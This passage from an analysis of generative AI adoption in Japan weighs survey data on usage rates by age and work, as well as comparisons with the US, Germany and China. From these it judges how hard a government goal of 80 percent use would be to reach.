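AI also became harder to avoid. Google puts Gemini on Android phones, and Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows. In June 2026, 29.0 percent of the Nippon Research Center's respondents used Gemini and 15.0 percent used Copilot, compared with 30.3 percent for ChatGPT. About 64 percent of AI users in the Consumer Commission's survey mainly used it on a smartphone. But built-in AI raises the ministry's rate only if people recognise it as an AI service.

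Many people also started using AI through work. In March 2026, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body, surveyed 2,000 people who used AI at work. It found that 30 percent of them had started in 2025 or later (*AIの動作・分析・利用等の説明に関する意識調査*, 2026). In the Consumer Commission's survey, people whose main use had moved from work or study to private life outnumbered those who had gone the other way by about 1.5 to 1.

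Data on small companies' spending on AI also suggest that these companies were responding to new products. *生成AI導入初期における中小企業の利用行動* (Konishi and Kubo, 2026) uses records from an online accounting service for 2022 to 2025. Small companies in different industries began paying for generative AI at roughly the same time. How far use then spread depended mainly on the industry and the digital tools its companies already had. All of this happened before the first plan could have had much effect.

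People also heard about AI from one another. By late 2025, ChatGPT was so well known in Japan that its nickname, Chappy (チャッピー), was nominated for buzzword of the year, according to the communications ministry.

None of these surveys can separate the causes, since someone may try a chatbot because it is free, it works well in Japanese and a colleague recommended it. But together these causes can explain the rise without the plan, which probably had almost no effect by early 2026. The plan may have had more effect since then, and the ministry's next survey could help show whether it has.

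### Who would have to start using AI

The ministry's rate of 58.8 percent is 21.2 points short of 80 percent. If use had kept growing by 32.1 points a year, as it did the previous year, Japan would have reached that level eight months later, around October 2026. The Nippon Research Center's June survey found a rate of 56.3 percent, which does not suggest that growth continued at that pace.

The past rise is a poor guide to future growth, partly because 6.6 of the 32.1 points came from a one-time change, the addition of teenagers to the survey. Young people also can't raise the overall rate much further. If everyone under 30 had used AI, it would be only five points higher. Nearly nine in ten non-users in the survey were 30 or over, and half were 50 or over.

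Even if everyone aged 15 to 49 had used AI, the overall rate would be 79.6 percent. The government therefore needs more users in their 50s and 60s to reach 80 percent. If everyone under 30 used AI, the share of AI users among people aged 30 to 69 would still have to rise from 46 to 70 percent.

The United States and Germany show how hard the 80 percent goal could be to reach. Both had a usage rate of 75.6 percent in early 2026, and in both only about half of people in their 60s had used AI. If Japan matched whichever of the two countries had the higher rate in each age group, its overall rate would be 79.0 percent, still slightly below the goal. In China, 86.5 percent of people in their 60s had used AI, but the doubts about the Chinese panel make this weak evidence of what is possible in Japan.

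Growth also tends to slow as fewer non-users remain. In the United States, use excluding teenagers rose by 22.5 percentage points in one year and 5.6 in the next. In Germany, the annual increase fell from 24.6 to 11.9 points. If use among people aged 20 to 69 in Japan grew by 12 points a year, it would reach 80 percent around mid-2028. Reaching 80 percent would take longer if growth slowed further, as it did in the United States.

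Some non-users may never be interested in AI. When the ministry asked about the most popular use, understanding information, 14.4 percent said they had no need to use AI for it and 11.9 percent said they didn't want to. Together they make up 26.3 percent, more than the 20 percent who could remain non-users under the goal, although some of them may use AI for other purposes.

The goal is much harder to reach if it includes people aged 70 or over. According to the ministry, 71.9 percent of people in their 70s and 37.1 percent of those aged 80 or over used the internet in 2025. Many of the others would have to get online before they could try a chatbot.
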